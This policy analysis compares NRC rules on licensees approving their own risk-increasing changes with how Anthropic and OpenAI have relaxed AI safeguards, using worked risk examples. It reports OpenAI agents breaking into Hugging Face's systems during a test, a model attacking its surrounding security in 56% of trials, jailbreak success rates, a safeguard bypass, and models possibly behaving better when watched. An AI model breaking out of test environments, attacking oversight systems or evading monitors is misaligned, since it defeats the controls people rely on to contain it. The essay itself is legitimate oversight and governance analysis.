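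This is a sensible reason to treat a pump with several good backups differently from one with none. But the result depends on the 0.02. If the other equipment would fail one time in ten, ΔCDF would be 2 × 10⁻⁶, four times the proposed limit. An NRC reviewer would no longer be able to question the 0.02 before the licensee installed the pump.

The staff's earlier acceptance of the PRA gives only partial protection here, because they may have accepted it for a request in which this pump and its backups hardly mattered. The committee recognizes that self-approval raises questions about the PRA's quality, uncertainties and later updates, but thinks decades of repeated peer reviews at operating plants show that licensees can manage these problems.

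### Room for 160 changes

The limit on total risk would do little to prevent a long series of small increases. A plant with a CDF of 2 × 10⁻⁵ has 8 × 10⁻⁵ left before it reaches 10⁻⁴. It therefore has room for

8 × 10⁻⁵ / 5 × 10⁻⁷ = 160

changes of about the maximum size. Core damage would then be five times as likely as at the start. At one change a month, this would take a little over 13 years.

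If the plant started with a LERF of 2 × 10⁻⁶, the LERF limits would also leave room for 160 changes, so they would not stop the series sooner. A newer plant with a CDF of 5 × 10⁻⁷ would have room for about 199 such changes, which together would make core damage 200 times as likely.

No licensee is likely to do exactly this. Most changes have a much smaller effect or none, some reduce risk, and each would have to satisfy the other requirements. If each change removed some defense in depth, the plant should fail to meet that principle long before the 160th change. But someone would have to notice the gradual loss, and each evaluation might show only a small part of it.

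A licensee might also divide one large change into smaller ones. A project that adds 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ to CDF would need NRC review, but three parts adding 4 × 10⁻⁷ each would not, unless the licensee had to evaluate them together. To prevent this, the NRC could define what counts as one change or limit the sum of self-approved increases. If it limited the sum to 5 × 10⁻⁶, for example, a licensee could make about ten changes of the maximum size before it had to ask for approval or reduce risk elsewhere.

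### Defense in depth without a reviewer

The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards is more concerned about the parts of the evaluation that are not quantified. It found detailed guidance on the PRA and the risk limits, but little on how a licensee should decide whether defense in depth and safety margins are still adequate. The draft's instruction on defense in depth is to provide "Documentation and justification of how defense-in-depth is maintained." The instruction on safety margins is equally brief.

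These decisions require a lot of qualitative judgment, which NRC staff now check when they review amendments. The NRC points licensees to the extensive discussion in Regulatory Guide 1.174. That discussion would help licensees identify the right questions, such as whether a change weakens a defense against common-cause failure, but it would not help them decide how much weakening is too much.

In the dispute over pumps that depend on containment pressure, the NRC staff and the committee read the same principle differently, although neither would have saved money by relaxing it. A licensee that approves its own changes has a financial reason to choose the more permissive reading.

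The committee recommends that the staff focus their early audits and inspections of self-approved changes on defense in depth and margins, then revise the guidance if they find problems.

Inspections after the fact are less reliable than review of every change. Suppose licensees make 100 changes, five of which wrongly weaken a layer of defense. Inspectors who choose ten changes at random have a 58 percent chance of missing all five. They can improve their odds by choosing the changes that look most important, but a change may look unimportant because the licensee's PRA omits the hazard that matters. An inspector who finds a problem may also have to ask the licensee to undo work it has already paid for.

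### Changing the calculation as well as the plant

The proposal would also relax the eighth criterion, on methods of analysis. Suppose a plant's approved method gives a peak fuel-cladding temperature of 2,000°F in some accident, and a newer method gives 1,700°F for the same plant. The licensee then makes a modification that raises the temperature by 200°F, so the new method gives 1,900°F.

If the licensee compared that figure with the old 2,000°F, the modification would seem to lower the temperature by 100 degrees, although it makes the fuel 200 degrees hotter. NRC staff rejected such comparisons in 1997 and said that a licensee had to analyze the plant before and after the change with the same valid method, such as one the NRC had already approved.

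The 1999 rule allows only "a small degree of flexibility in methods" when the results become less conservative. Otherwise, the licensee needs an amendment to adopt a method that the NRC has not approved for that purpose. The NRC now argues that this restriction discourages licensees from using better software. The old 2,000°F figure may have been too pessimistic.

Under the proposal, a licensee could adopt a new method without prior NRC review if the NRC had approved the licensee's program for verification, validation and uncertainty quantification. Verification checks that the software solves its equations correctly. Validation compares its predictions with measurements, and uncertainty quantification estimates how far the predictions could be from the truth. The approval would have to cover the kind of analysis involved, and the new method would have to meet the program's criteria. This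 would be another case of the NRC approving a way of making decisions instead of each decision.

The NRC would then pay less attention to the pessimistic assumptions built into a particular method. That is reasonable if validation is good. But the 300-degree difference between the old and new methods may also have protected against effects that neither method models, and a validation test can detect such an effect only if the experiment includes it.

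The NRC thinks the option could be especially useful for advanced reactors, because their developers could update methods as operating data arrive. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards expects it to appeal more to established vendors, which have decades of experience and test results. A new developer without such a record might have trouble showing that its method is credible. The committee found that the draft guidance focused largely on existing plants and recommended that the staff consider broadening it.

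### Alternatives to exemptions

The proposal would keep NRC review in some cases. New sections 50.220 and 52.220 would let licensees and applicants propose their own risk-informed or performance-based criteria in place of prescriptive ones, without requesting an exemption. They would still have to submit the criteria for review and maintain defense in depth and safety margins.

An applicant could also depart from the general design criteria if it justified the departure. The NRC would remove a specific requirement to analyze accidents in which a control rod drops or shoots out of the core. Applicants could propose a different accident for testing their reactivity controls, the systems that regulate the chain reaction.

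Under the draft guidance, applicants should specify numerical values or performance targets, have a panel weigh the evidence, and consider the cumulative effect of their alternatives. The committee supports the approach and expects a sound technical basis for the alternative criteria to make review efficient.

Nieh has called exemptions "inefficient" and "not predictable", and Mike Franovich, another NRC official, told Nuclear News that the goal is not to regulate by exemptions. Some exemptions seem to serve little purpose. In 2024 the NRC added definitions to its rule on engineering codes, but the rule did not let licensees request alternatives to them, so plants that wanted to use different definitions needed exemptions. The proposal would let them request an alternative instead.

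For larger changes, the new route would weaken the separate compliance check in the first principle. South Texas had to show that special circumstances justified its exemptions. If the NRC accepted alternative criteria, a plant that met them would comply with the regulations and have no exemption to justify. The loss may be small, since the low risk estimate at South Texas supplied most of the evidence for special circumstances. The NRC would then have to rely more on the requirement to maintain defense in depth and safety margins.

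### Comments, timing and the people who would check

The risk limits for self-approval are still a proposal. Nieh said in July that the Commission aimed to review a final rule around the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to Power Magazine.

The NRC allowed 45 days for comment on a document of more than 500 pages. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026) asked for another 30 days because of the length and importance of the rule. Judi Greenwald, who heads the group, sees many potential benefits in the NRC's current proposals, but she wants the agency to consider the comments on all of them together so that the new rules work as one system. The advisory committee raised a similar concern about the July package, warning that the breadth of the changes and the speed of the work could produce contradictions. It also warned that removing prescriptive rules could introduce new safety vulnerabilities.

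If licensees approve more changes themselves, NRC reviewers will have fewer applications. The agency could use some of the time saved for the audits the committee recommends, if it has enough experienced staff. It has been losing people faster than usual, and the White House budget proposal for fiscal 2027 would cut nearly 200 more full-time positions, according to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD*. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May that the agency had lost its "very senior, most experienced folks". Auditing defense in depth takes experienced people because there is no numerical limit to check against.

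The NRC is also narrowing the advisory committee's role. The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026) describes a rule that the agency published on November 17. The rule will take effect on February 1, 2027, unless the agency receives significant adverse comments by December 17. It drops a provision for referring license amendments to the committee and ends the committee's authority to recommend a new rule and receive a response within 90 days.

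Nieh said the change would focus the committee on the most novel and safety-significant issues. The committee's chairman, Greg Halnon, said the rule reflected its mission. The Commission could still ask the committee for a particular study. But if the committee later concluded that licensees were misjudging defense in depth, it could no longer formally recommend a rule change and expect a reply within 90 days.

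## How AI safeguards are relaxed today

An AI safeguard is a measure that limits harm from an AI model. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, run separate programs that block misuse, restrict who may use a model, and monitor what it does. A developer can relax these protections in four ways:

- rewrite its frontier safety framework, the published policy on which capabilities require which safeguards;
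- loosen a safeguard on a model that people already use;
- open a restricted capability to more users;
- resume training or other work that it stopped for safety reasons.

Two American companies provide recent examples: Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes the GPT models.

### Anthropic drops a commitment to pause

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy required the company to apply stricter safeguards if a model reached a stated capability, such as giving significant help to someone making a biological weapon. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund on the blog of the research organization GovAI.

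Under version 2.2 of the policy, from May 2025, Anthropic would restrict a model's use and further training if it could not show that the required safeguards were in place. It could rely on temporary measures only if they gave the same level of assurance. If those were also inadequate, it would withdraw the model. It would also pause training any equally capable model until it met the stricter security standard.

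Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on February 24, 2026, dropped the general commitment to pause. Anthropic still promises to keep its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons, whatever other companies do. But stronger measures, such as security that could stop a hostile state from stealing a model, are now recommendations for the whole industry.

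In the announcement, Anthropic (2026) explained that its tests often could not settle whether a model had crossed a threshold, that governments had been slow to act, and that one company might be unable to implement some of the higher safeguards alone. It argued in the policy that if a careful developer paused while others went ahead, the least careful ones would set the pace of development.

Williams and Freund think the change makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, but they still prefer it to a commitment the company would not keep. They also report Anthropic's argument that the old policy gave it a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because the declaration would trigger expensive safeguards or a pause.

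Two weeks earlier, on February 10, Anthropic (2026) had determined that Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet do all the work of an entry-level researcher at the company, but acknowledged that this ability was becoming hard to rule out. If the model had crossed that threshold, Anthropic would have had to make a case that it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing harmful goals of its own. Version 3.0 removed the threshold and kept only a higher one. Anthropic still published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, which gave the public much of the same information, but the company was no longer committed to making the full case.

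Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, proposed changes. The board approved them in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic describes as an external body. Anthropic mentions no other outside review before version 3.0 took effect. It published its reasons for the new version and a first report on the risks of its models, but the announcement contains no estimate of how much the change would add to those risks.

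To compensate, Anthropic promised a Risk Report every three to six months and a public list of nonbinding safety goals. Williams and Freund value both but point out that the company sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact.

Anthropic had revised the policy four more times by July 8, according to the change log in version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. Some revisions strengthened oversight. Since April, for example, the Trust has been able to request an external review of a Risk Report. Another revision narrowed guaranteed access to unredacted reports from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200 employees.

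The July revision also clarified the remaining threshold for AI that automates research. Anthropic would not consider it crossed if overall AI progress were steady or slowing, even if AI tools had made that progress dramatically faster than it would otherwise have been. The same threshold determines when an external review is mandatory and when some of the company's promises to delay development apply. Narrowing its definition can therefore make both take effect later, without changing the wording of the promises.

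### A looser biology filter

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, a classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers, blocked almost all biology questions and sent them to a less capable model. This inconvenienced people who wanted help with a lab result or a biology course. On August 7 the company announced a less restrictive classifier in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026).

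Anthropic rewrote the rules that define harmful content and retrained the classifier on them. In its own tests, the new version diverted about 85 percent fewer biology requests. It still diverted questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design, fields with both medical and military uses.

The company checked that the classifier would still "generally trigger" on harmful requests and on research with both kinds of use, but it did not publish how many harmful requests the old and new versions missed. The 85 percent figure cannot answer that question, because almost all the diverted requests may be harmless. Suppose people send 100 harmful requests, and the old classifier diverts 99 of them along with 100,000 harmless ones. These are the old result and two possible results for the new version:

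| | Harmless requests diverted | Harmful requests missed | Fall in total diversions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old classifier | 100,000 | 1 | – |
| New classifier, equally good at catching harm | 15,000 | 1 | 84.9% |
| New classifier, worse at catching harm | 15,000 | 10 | 84.9% |

A more accurate classifier can divert fewer harmless requests without missing more harmful ones, and Anthropic says the new version is better at telling them apart. But the company also says the original filter had a safety margin, a band of probably harmless requests that it blocked as a precaution, and the update narrowed this band. The published figures don't show how much of the improvement came from greater accuracy and how much from accepting more risk.

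Anthropic does not name the person or committee that approved the change. Experts inside and outside the company commented on it, but the announcement does not mention an outside test of the retrained classifier. It also does not describe any new measure to compensate for the narrower margin, though the remaining restrictions limit what users can do.

The founder of a software company told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of interruptions (*Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026). With the changes Anthropic announced on September 1, some users could see roughly 60 percent fewer interventions on cybersecurity.

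### Access to Astra's hacking abilities

On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that its coming model, Astra, had reached the Critical level in its frontier safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. By September 1, the company had concluded that Astra had reached that level. A model is at this level for cybersecurity if it can, without human help, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and write working attacks on them, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets from a general instruction.

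OpenAI still planned to release the model, now called GPT-6 Astra, but with limits on its most advanced hacking abilities. In *Path to Astra* (2026), the company said that a small group of testers could use it for advanced cybersecurity work first, and that a program called Daybreak Blue would then extend this access to more people who defend computer systems. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that the model itself would go first to a limited set of organizations and then, within days, to paying ChatGPT users.

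OpenAI expected the safeguards to cause more friction at launch than it intended in the long run, and planned to adjust them and widen access. The argument for this is that defenders can use the model to find and fix flaws before attackers exploit them.

The company published some evidence on the safeguards. In tests with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's restrictions, Astra refused 91.5 percent of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59 percent for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. An attacker can try more than once, however. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 percent chance of getting past the model, the chance that at least one of ten would succeed is

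1 − 0.915¹⁰ ≈ 0.59

Real attempts are not independent, and an attacker would also have to get past classifiers and other checks. OpenAI makes the model refuse a broader range of requests from accounts it considers higher risk.

The refusal rate is a poor guide to the danger of wider access, because people with permission to do advanced cyber work need a model that refuses less. For these users, safety depends more on how well OpenAI selects and monitors them. The announcement includes no selection criteria and no results on how well the selection works. Anthropic's version 2.2 had a clearer standard. The company had to demonstrate that other controls, such as vetting and monitoring, gave equivalent assurance before it gave trusted users a model with fewer safeguards.

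OpenAI itself judged the safeguards sufficient for release. It used internal and external red-teaming, in which experts try to defeat the safeguards, but does not report that any outsider had to agree to the release. In Axios's *Exclusive: OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), a White House official said the company had voluntarily told the administration about its earlier plan to delay the model. This notice did not give the government a say in when the delay would end.

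### OpenAI restarts its training

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI responded by stopping research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools with access to the internet. For two weeks it also paused reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good results, on its latest models intended for release.

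OpenAI considered each type of work separately before letting it resume. Some work resumed under new controls, while other work needed further changes. On August 18, the company's largest planned training run and much of the work with Astra were still on hold. OpenAI restarted the training run on August 28, after putting new safety and security requirements in place.

Under the new controls, OpenAI isolated risky work so that one breach would not be enough to reach the internet. It also required automated monitoring of all reinforcement learning and tests in which its more capable models used tools. If the system detected a likely violation of a critical security boundary, staff had 30 minutes to establish conclusively that it was a false alarm. Otherwise they were supposed to pause the work. OpenAI estimated that monitoring used about 20 percent as much computing power as the monitored models.

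OpenAI believes the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the break-in. Its internal research lacked some of those protections, which is a reason to apply any rule on safeguards to internal work as well as to products.

OpenAI also tested whether its models would attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving an assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56 percent of tests without the usual safeguards, and Astra never did. This is encouraging evidence about Astra when it was tested, but the large run was meant to produce future versions of the model, and further training could change their behavior.

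OpenAI's monitoring depends partly on reading the reasoning a model writes out as it works. In its safety overview of GPT-6 Astra, the company acknowledged findings that might affect how well this monitoring works, and concluded that it also needed methods that do not rely on written reasoning.

OpenAI set the conditions for the restart and decided when it had met them. On August 18 it said it intended to involve external organizations as its approach developed, but neither announcement mentions an outside review of the conditions before the restart. The company also said it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, most of which dates from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

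### Adjusting safeguards to competitors

A developer may also argue that it should not have to keep a safeguard that its competitors lack. Anthropic's first policy allowed for this only in an extreme emergency, such as when a reckless developer was close to causing a global catastrophe. Williams and Freund trace how later versions broadened the exception. Under version 2.2, Anthropic could lower its required safeguards if another developer without equivalent protections had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds and posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic would then have had to acknowledge the overall risk and urge the US government to act.

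In version 3.0 the starting point is different. Anthropic begins with more modest promises and adds to them in three situations:

- If Anthropic is clearly ahead in developing a highly capable model, it will delay development and release until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- If all competitors with such models can make a strong argument of this kind, Anthropic will match or exceed their protection and delay its own work until it does.
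- If one competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could put in place at similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay anything.

In April the company added that it remained free to pause in other circumstances.

The argument for considering competitors is that a safeguard achieves little if an attacker can get the same help from another company's model. The argument holds only if the other model is as capable. In August, Anthropic's tests showed that Fable 5 could give a malicious user biological capabilities unavailable elsewhere, so the argument would not have justified removing Fable 5's biology filter.

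Even where the argument is correct for each company, the combined result can be bad. Suppose five developers each add 0.1 percentage points to the yearly chance of a catastrophe, for a total of 0.5 percent. If one loosens its safeguards and doubles its share, the total rises to 0.6 percent, and the company can say that most of the risk comes from others. If all five do the same, the total is 1 percent. This combined increase would not show up under a rule based only on one company's increase.

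Anthropic has a partial check on such reasoning. If a comparison with competitors plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, its board and the Trust must both approve the Risk Report. The report must also explain what the company knows about its competitors and what it has done to encourage regulation.

### Duties to explain and duties to get approval

Anthropic's current policy mostly requires the company to explain changes. When a change needs approval, the approver is usually part of the company or connected to it.

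| Change or decision | What Anthropic must explain or publish | Whose approval it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Rewriting the policy | The new version, by the day it takes effect, with a list of changes | The board, in consultation with the Trust |
| Changing a safeguard described in a Risk Report | Noteworthy changes, generally in a later Risk Report | The policy names nobody specifically for this, but the Responsible Scaling Officer approves relevant deployment decisions |
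| Going ahead largely because competitors pose similar risks | The comparison with competitors | The board and the Trust |
| Heavily redacting a Risk Report on a highly capable model | An outside reviewer's public comments | The Trust approves the choice of reviewer, who cannot block the decision |

The provision on changed safeguards comes closest to a rule on relaxing them. Anthropic must either keep to the practices described in its Risk Report or report noteworthy departures, and it should make "a strong attempt" to ensure that lasting changes do not significantly increase risk. The provision does not define "noteworthy" or "significantly". A report may describe safeguards as they stood up to 30 days before publication, and the next report may follow six months later, so a change could go unreported for about seven months. Anthropic announced its change to the biology filter much sooner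 than this provision required.

Anthropic describes California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI as early examples of governments requiring developers to create and publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risks. Williams and Freund add that SB 53 requires quarterly reports on catastrophic risk and that the EU code calls for Safety and Security Reports. These are duties to explain, and neither account describes a duty to get a regulator's consent before relaxing a safeguard. However, the accounts don't set out in detail what the laws require when a developer changes its framework.

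A company can also keep its voluntary policy and its legal commitments in different documents. Anthropic, for example, has a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for its statutory obligations. Readers have to check both to know whether a change to the voluntary policy affects a legal duty.

The US government did control one decision in 2026. On June 12, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and a less restricted version called Mythos 5, the government applied export controls to both. Amazon researchers had found a way around some of Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. The order barred access by foreign nationals. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone.

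Anthropic gives its account in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). It found that several weaker models could identify the same software flaws, so it did not consider the bypass serious. It still trained a new classifier, which blocked the technique more than 99 percent of the time but also flagged more harmless requests. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Department of Commerce, tested the old and new safeguards. According to Anthropic, the center's researchers agreed that both were extremely strong. The government let some US organizations use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30.

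In this case an outside body tested the safeguards before access returned, and Anthropic could not restore full access without the government's agreement. But the government had that power only because of an export order covering two particular models. Within six weeks after the government lifted the order, Anthropic loosened Fable 5's biology filter and mentioned no government approval.

Anthropic has since offered to give government partners early access to its most advanced models and their safeguards for testing, but not a right to block a release. The company writes in its policy that it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must make a case for the safety of their systems, and whether each case is adequate.

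## Whether the five principles could govern AI safeguards

Several published proposals borrow from nuclear regulation to manage AI risk, but none of those below applies Regulatory Guide 1.174 itself. They cover parts of the problem, such as how much risk to accept and how to test a safeguard. Most concern whether a developer should train or release a model, not whether the developer may later weaken a safeguard on a model already in use.

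### Removing account review

In this invented example, a developer has three safeguards against people who want an AI model's help with a serious crime, such as making a chemical weapon. It has trained the model to refuse. It runs a classifier on whatever the model doesn't refuse. Its staff also review suspicious accounts and close some before the user has enough help. People make 1,000 serious misuse attempts a year:

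- 10 percent of the attempts, or 100, get past refusal training.
- The classifier misses 5 percent of those, which leaves 5.
- Half of the remaining attempts escape account review, which leaves 2.5 successes a year.

A success here means that the user gets the dangerous help, not that the crime itself succeeds. The developer wants to stop reviewing accounts because the work is expensive and sometimes locks out legitimate researchers. The result depends heavily on the classifier:

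| | Classifier misses 5% of what passes refusal | Classifier misses 30% of what passes refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Successes a year with account review | 2.5 | 15 |
| Successes a year without it | 5 | 30 |
| Increase | 2.5 | 15 |

A developer could easily believe that the first column described its system when the second did. Suppose it tests the classifier on all 1,000 attempts and the classifier misses 50, or 5 percent. If the misses are spread evenly, five are among the 100 attempts that get past refusal training. But the classifier might miss only 20 of the 900 attempts that the model would refuse anyway, and 30 of the 100 that it would answer. The overall miss rate would still be 5 percent, but the rate that matters, the one for attempts the model would answer, would be 30 percent. The developer can find that rate only by testing the classifier on attempts that the model answers.

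### Binding requirements

The counterpart of the first principle would be a law or regulator's order that requires particular safeguards and lets someone outside the company grant exceptions. Current laws mostly require developers to publish and explain their policies, which they can then rewrite. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) points out that there is no universal standard of acceptable risk, so each developer sets its own. If a developer can change a requirement whenever it wants to relax a safeguard, complying with it adds nothing to the other four principles.

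Voluntary standards may still have some legal force. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) argue in *Catastrophic Liability* that US courts can use them to decide whether a company was negligent. Courts consider what is reasonable as well as what is common. In a 1932 case, a tugboat's owner breached the duty of care because the boat had no working radio receiver, although tugboats commonly went without one. The court compared the cost of a receiver with the value of the lost cargo. A court could similarly compare the cost of account review with the harm it would have prevented.

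But a lawsuit usually comes after the harm, and the victims would have to show that the missing safeguard caused it. The developer also can't be sure beforehand which safeguards a court would expect.

The best current substitute for a licensing basis is a written safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) presents one for a hypothetical AI assistant with refusal training, classifiers, identity checks and account bans. One of its main claims is that the developer will keep the safeguards in place and effective for as long as the assistant is available. A developer that had published this case could not drop account review without either breaking its word or making a new case. It could make the promise binding by putting the safety case into contracts with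 customers or a government.

### Independent layers

The second principle, defense in depth, has an obvious counterpart in AI, since developers already use several safeguards at once. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (Ee, O'Brien and colleagues, 2023) applies the NRC's definition of defense in depth to AI and recommends that developers use multiple independent measures for the most important categories of safety and security work.

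They also described an accident that shows why independence matters. In 1961 a US bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and released two nuclear bombs. One of them had four safety mechanisms. The fall disengaged one and the breakup of the aircraft disabled two more, so a single switch prevented a nuclear explosion. An engineer who only counted the mechanisms would have greatly overestimated the protection.

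AI safeguards can also fail together. If a developer trains the model and the classifier on similar examples of harmful requests, an unusual phrasing may get past both. Account review may depend on the classifier too. In the system Clymer and colleagues describe, the classifiers log the requests they block, and the developer suspends and eventually bans users who keep making suspicious requests. If the classifier misses a harmful request, reviewers have less evidence.

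What is missing is an agreed list of layers, like the NRC's four, and data on how often they fail together. A rough substitute would group safeguards by what they do:

1. Refusal training and classifiers prevent the model from giving dangerous help.
2. Monitoring and account review detect people who are getting such help anyway.
3. Account bans and reports to the police limit what those people can do with it.

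The developer could then apply the guide's questions about common-cause failure, for example by asking whether the remaining safeguards rely on the same training data, underlying model or team.

Removing account review would do badly on this test even if it added only 2.5 successes a year, because account review is the only safeguard in the example that works after the model has answered. The NRC would not let a licensee give up its emergency warnings on the grounds that an accident was unlikely. By the same reasoning, a developer could not justify dropping account review on the grounds that its classifier was good.

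### Margin below a danger threshold

The AI counterpart of a safety margin depends on what the model can do. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) distinguishes two kinds of safety case for misuse. In an inability case, the developer argues that the model isn't capable enough to help with a serious crime, so the margin is the gap between its measured capability and the dangerous level. Once the model is capable enough, the developer needs a control case based on its safeguards, and the margin is how far those safeguards exceed what is needed to stop likely attackers.

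Neither margin has a natural unit. Engineers can state the margin on fuel cladding in degrees, but nobody knows how much danger separates a score of 60 on a biology test from a threshold of 70. Users may also find capabilities in a model that the developer's testers missed. And a model might behave better during a test than in ordinary use. Clymer and colleagues say a developer has to justify assuming that it won't.

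Time is probably the best substitute for a control case. In the method of Clymer and colleagues, experts write a representative set of harmful requests, and red-teamers try to get the assistant to fulfill them. The developer plots how many requests each red-teamer gets fulfilled against the hours spent evading the safeguards. Real bans would interrupt the search for weaknesses, so during the main test the developer just tells red-teamers when it would have banned them and adds hours to their time. A second team finds out how many hours to add by trying to get new accounts past the identity checks.

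This method suits the account-review proposal well because it measures the effect of bans separately. Suppose an attacker needs 20 hours to get past the model and classifier, and bans add another 60. If most amateurs would give up after 50 hours, the current safeguards have a margin of 30 hours. Without bans, an amateur could succeed in 20 hours, 30 hours before most would give up.

A developer can also build in margin without estimating probabilities. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) notes that the nuclear industry still uses deterministic tests alongside probabilistic analysis. A developer could similarly require the remaining safeguards to withstand a fixed set of severe attacks by people with more skill, time and money than the expected attackers.

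### A limit on added risk

The obvious counterpart of ΔCDF is the increase in successful misuse. But according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), developers most often base decisions on capability thresholds, like those in Anthropic's policy, rather than on estimated risk.

A capability threshold can't determine whether a developer may relax a safeguard. The model in the example is equally capable with or without account review, so removing the review would not move it across any threshold. The developer needs some estimate of how the change affects risk.

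In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) think limits on the likelihood and severity of harm are better in principle than capability thresholds, but that risk estimates are too unreliable to decide a case alone. They recommend using risk limits to help set capability thresholds and relying mainly on those thresholds. A company could also compare a risk estimate directly with a limit, as long as the result only informs the decision. The NRC treats PRA results in much the same way.

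The number of successful serious misuse attempts per year could serve as a proxy for harm, as core damage frequency does at a reactor. The developer would estimate this number with and without the proposed change and take the difference. Clymer and colleagues use a similar subtraction to find the added risk from releasing an assistant. They estimate how many amateurs would attempt a crime without the assistant, how much time it would save them, and how much of that saving the safeguards would remove.

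Someone would still have to choose the limit. Suppose a regulator accepted at most 30 successes a year from one developer and, like the NRC, let a single change add at most a tenth of that, or 3. Removing account review would then be acceptable if it added 2.5 successes a year but not if it added 15.

Other industries are not much help in choosing the figure of 30. Koessler and colleagues report that the acceptable frequency for an accident that kills 1,000 people ranges from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻¹¹ per year, a 100,000-fold difference, depending on the industry and country. They think regulators are the most legitimate actors to set limits for AI, because setting them means deciding how to weigh harms against benefits and how cautious to be.

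The appropriate size of a limit also depends on which risks it covers. The US aerospace industry replaced separate limits of 30 × 10⁻⁶ each for launch risks from debris, toxic gas and blast with one limit of 10⁻⁴ for all three combined. If an AI regulator set separate limits for biological, chemical and cyber misuse, each would have to be smaller than a combined limit.

A regulator could also consider what a safeguard costs. In Britain and elsewhere, companies in some industries must reduce risks in a middle range until further reductions would cost grossly more than they are worth. If account review costs $5 million a year, the developer pays $2 million per success prevented in the first case and about $330,000 in the second. Neither figure seems grossly disproportionate if one success could lead to many deaths, but a developer might reasonably drop the review if nearly all successes were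 harmless.

### Monitoring after the change

AI developers have an advantage over nuclear licensees in monitoring their safeguards. When people use a model through the developer's servers, the developer can log their requests and how the safeguards respond, while a licensee may wait years for an emergency that tests its equipment.

Clymer and colleagues base their monitoring on continued red-teaming. After release, the red team looks for new weaknesses and tracks the methods circulating on social media and black markets. The developer uses the results to forecast risk, then strengthens the safeguards or restricts access before the estimated risk reaches the limit. In their safety case, Clymer and colleagues assume the developer can do this within one month, though they call that period an arbitrary placeholder.

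Usually, however, no outside body has the right to see the results or to make the developer act on them. If a developer stopped reviewing accounts, it would also lose some of the evidence about whether stopping was safe, just as plants lost evidence when they tested their containments less often.

The developer could keep reviewing a random tenth of its accounts, but that would catch few serious cases. In the example, full review stops 2.5 attempts a year, so reviewing a tenth of the accounts would catch about one case every four years. If the classifier is worse, full review stops 15 a year, and reviewing a tenth would catch 1.5. The developer would learn more by measuring each month how long red-teamers need to get past the remaining safeguards.

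It would also have to repeat the analysis when circumstances change. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) gives the example of an AI system with access to an email inbox. The decision to allow that access needs to be reviewed if a more capable system replaces the original or if people start using the inbox for more confidential information. The NRC likewise expects licensees to have procedures for acting when an assumption behind an earlier decision changes or turns out to be wrong.

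### Five premises

The argument for using a similar rule for AI depends on five premises:

1. There is a stable baseline to compare a change with.
2. The developer can estimate how much the change adds to risk.
3. The safeguards fail independently enough.
4. Someone can detect harm in time to reverse the change.
5. A competent reviewer can refuse the change.

A developer can test one version of a model with and without a safeguard. This comparison needs a stable baseline for only a few weeks, so it is possible even though the developer may replace the model within months, while a reactor may run for decades with the same basic design.

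The wider baseline is less settled. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* finds that developers measure added risk from different starting points, including human performance. Koessler and colleagues say it is also unclear whether to count the risk from competitors' models. The developer's current safeguards are a better baseline for a proposal to relax one of them, just as the NRC compares a change with the plant's existing licensing basis. A limit on total risk would still be necessary in case those safeguards were already too weak.

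The premise that the change in risk can be estimated holds better for account review than for most safeguards, because the developer can count the serious attempts that reviewers stop. If reviewers stop an average of 2.5 a year, the chance that they will stop eight or more in a given year is less than 1 percent. If they average 15, the chance is 98 percent. A year of good records would therefore usually show which column of the table applies, whereas no nuclear licensee could check a core damage estimate that quickly.

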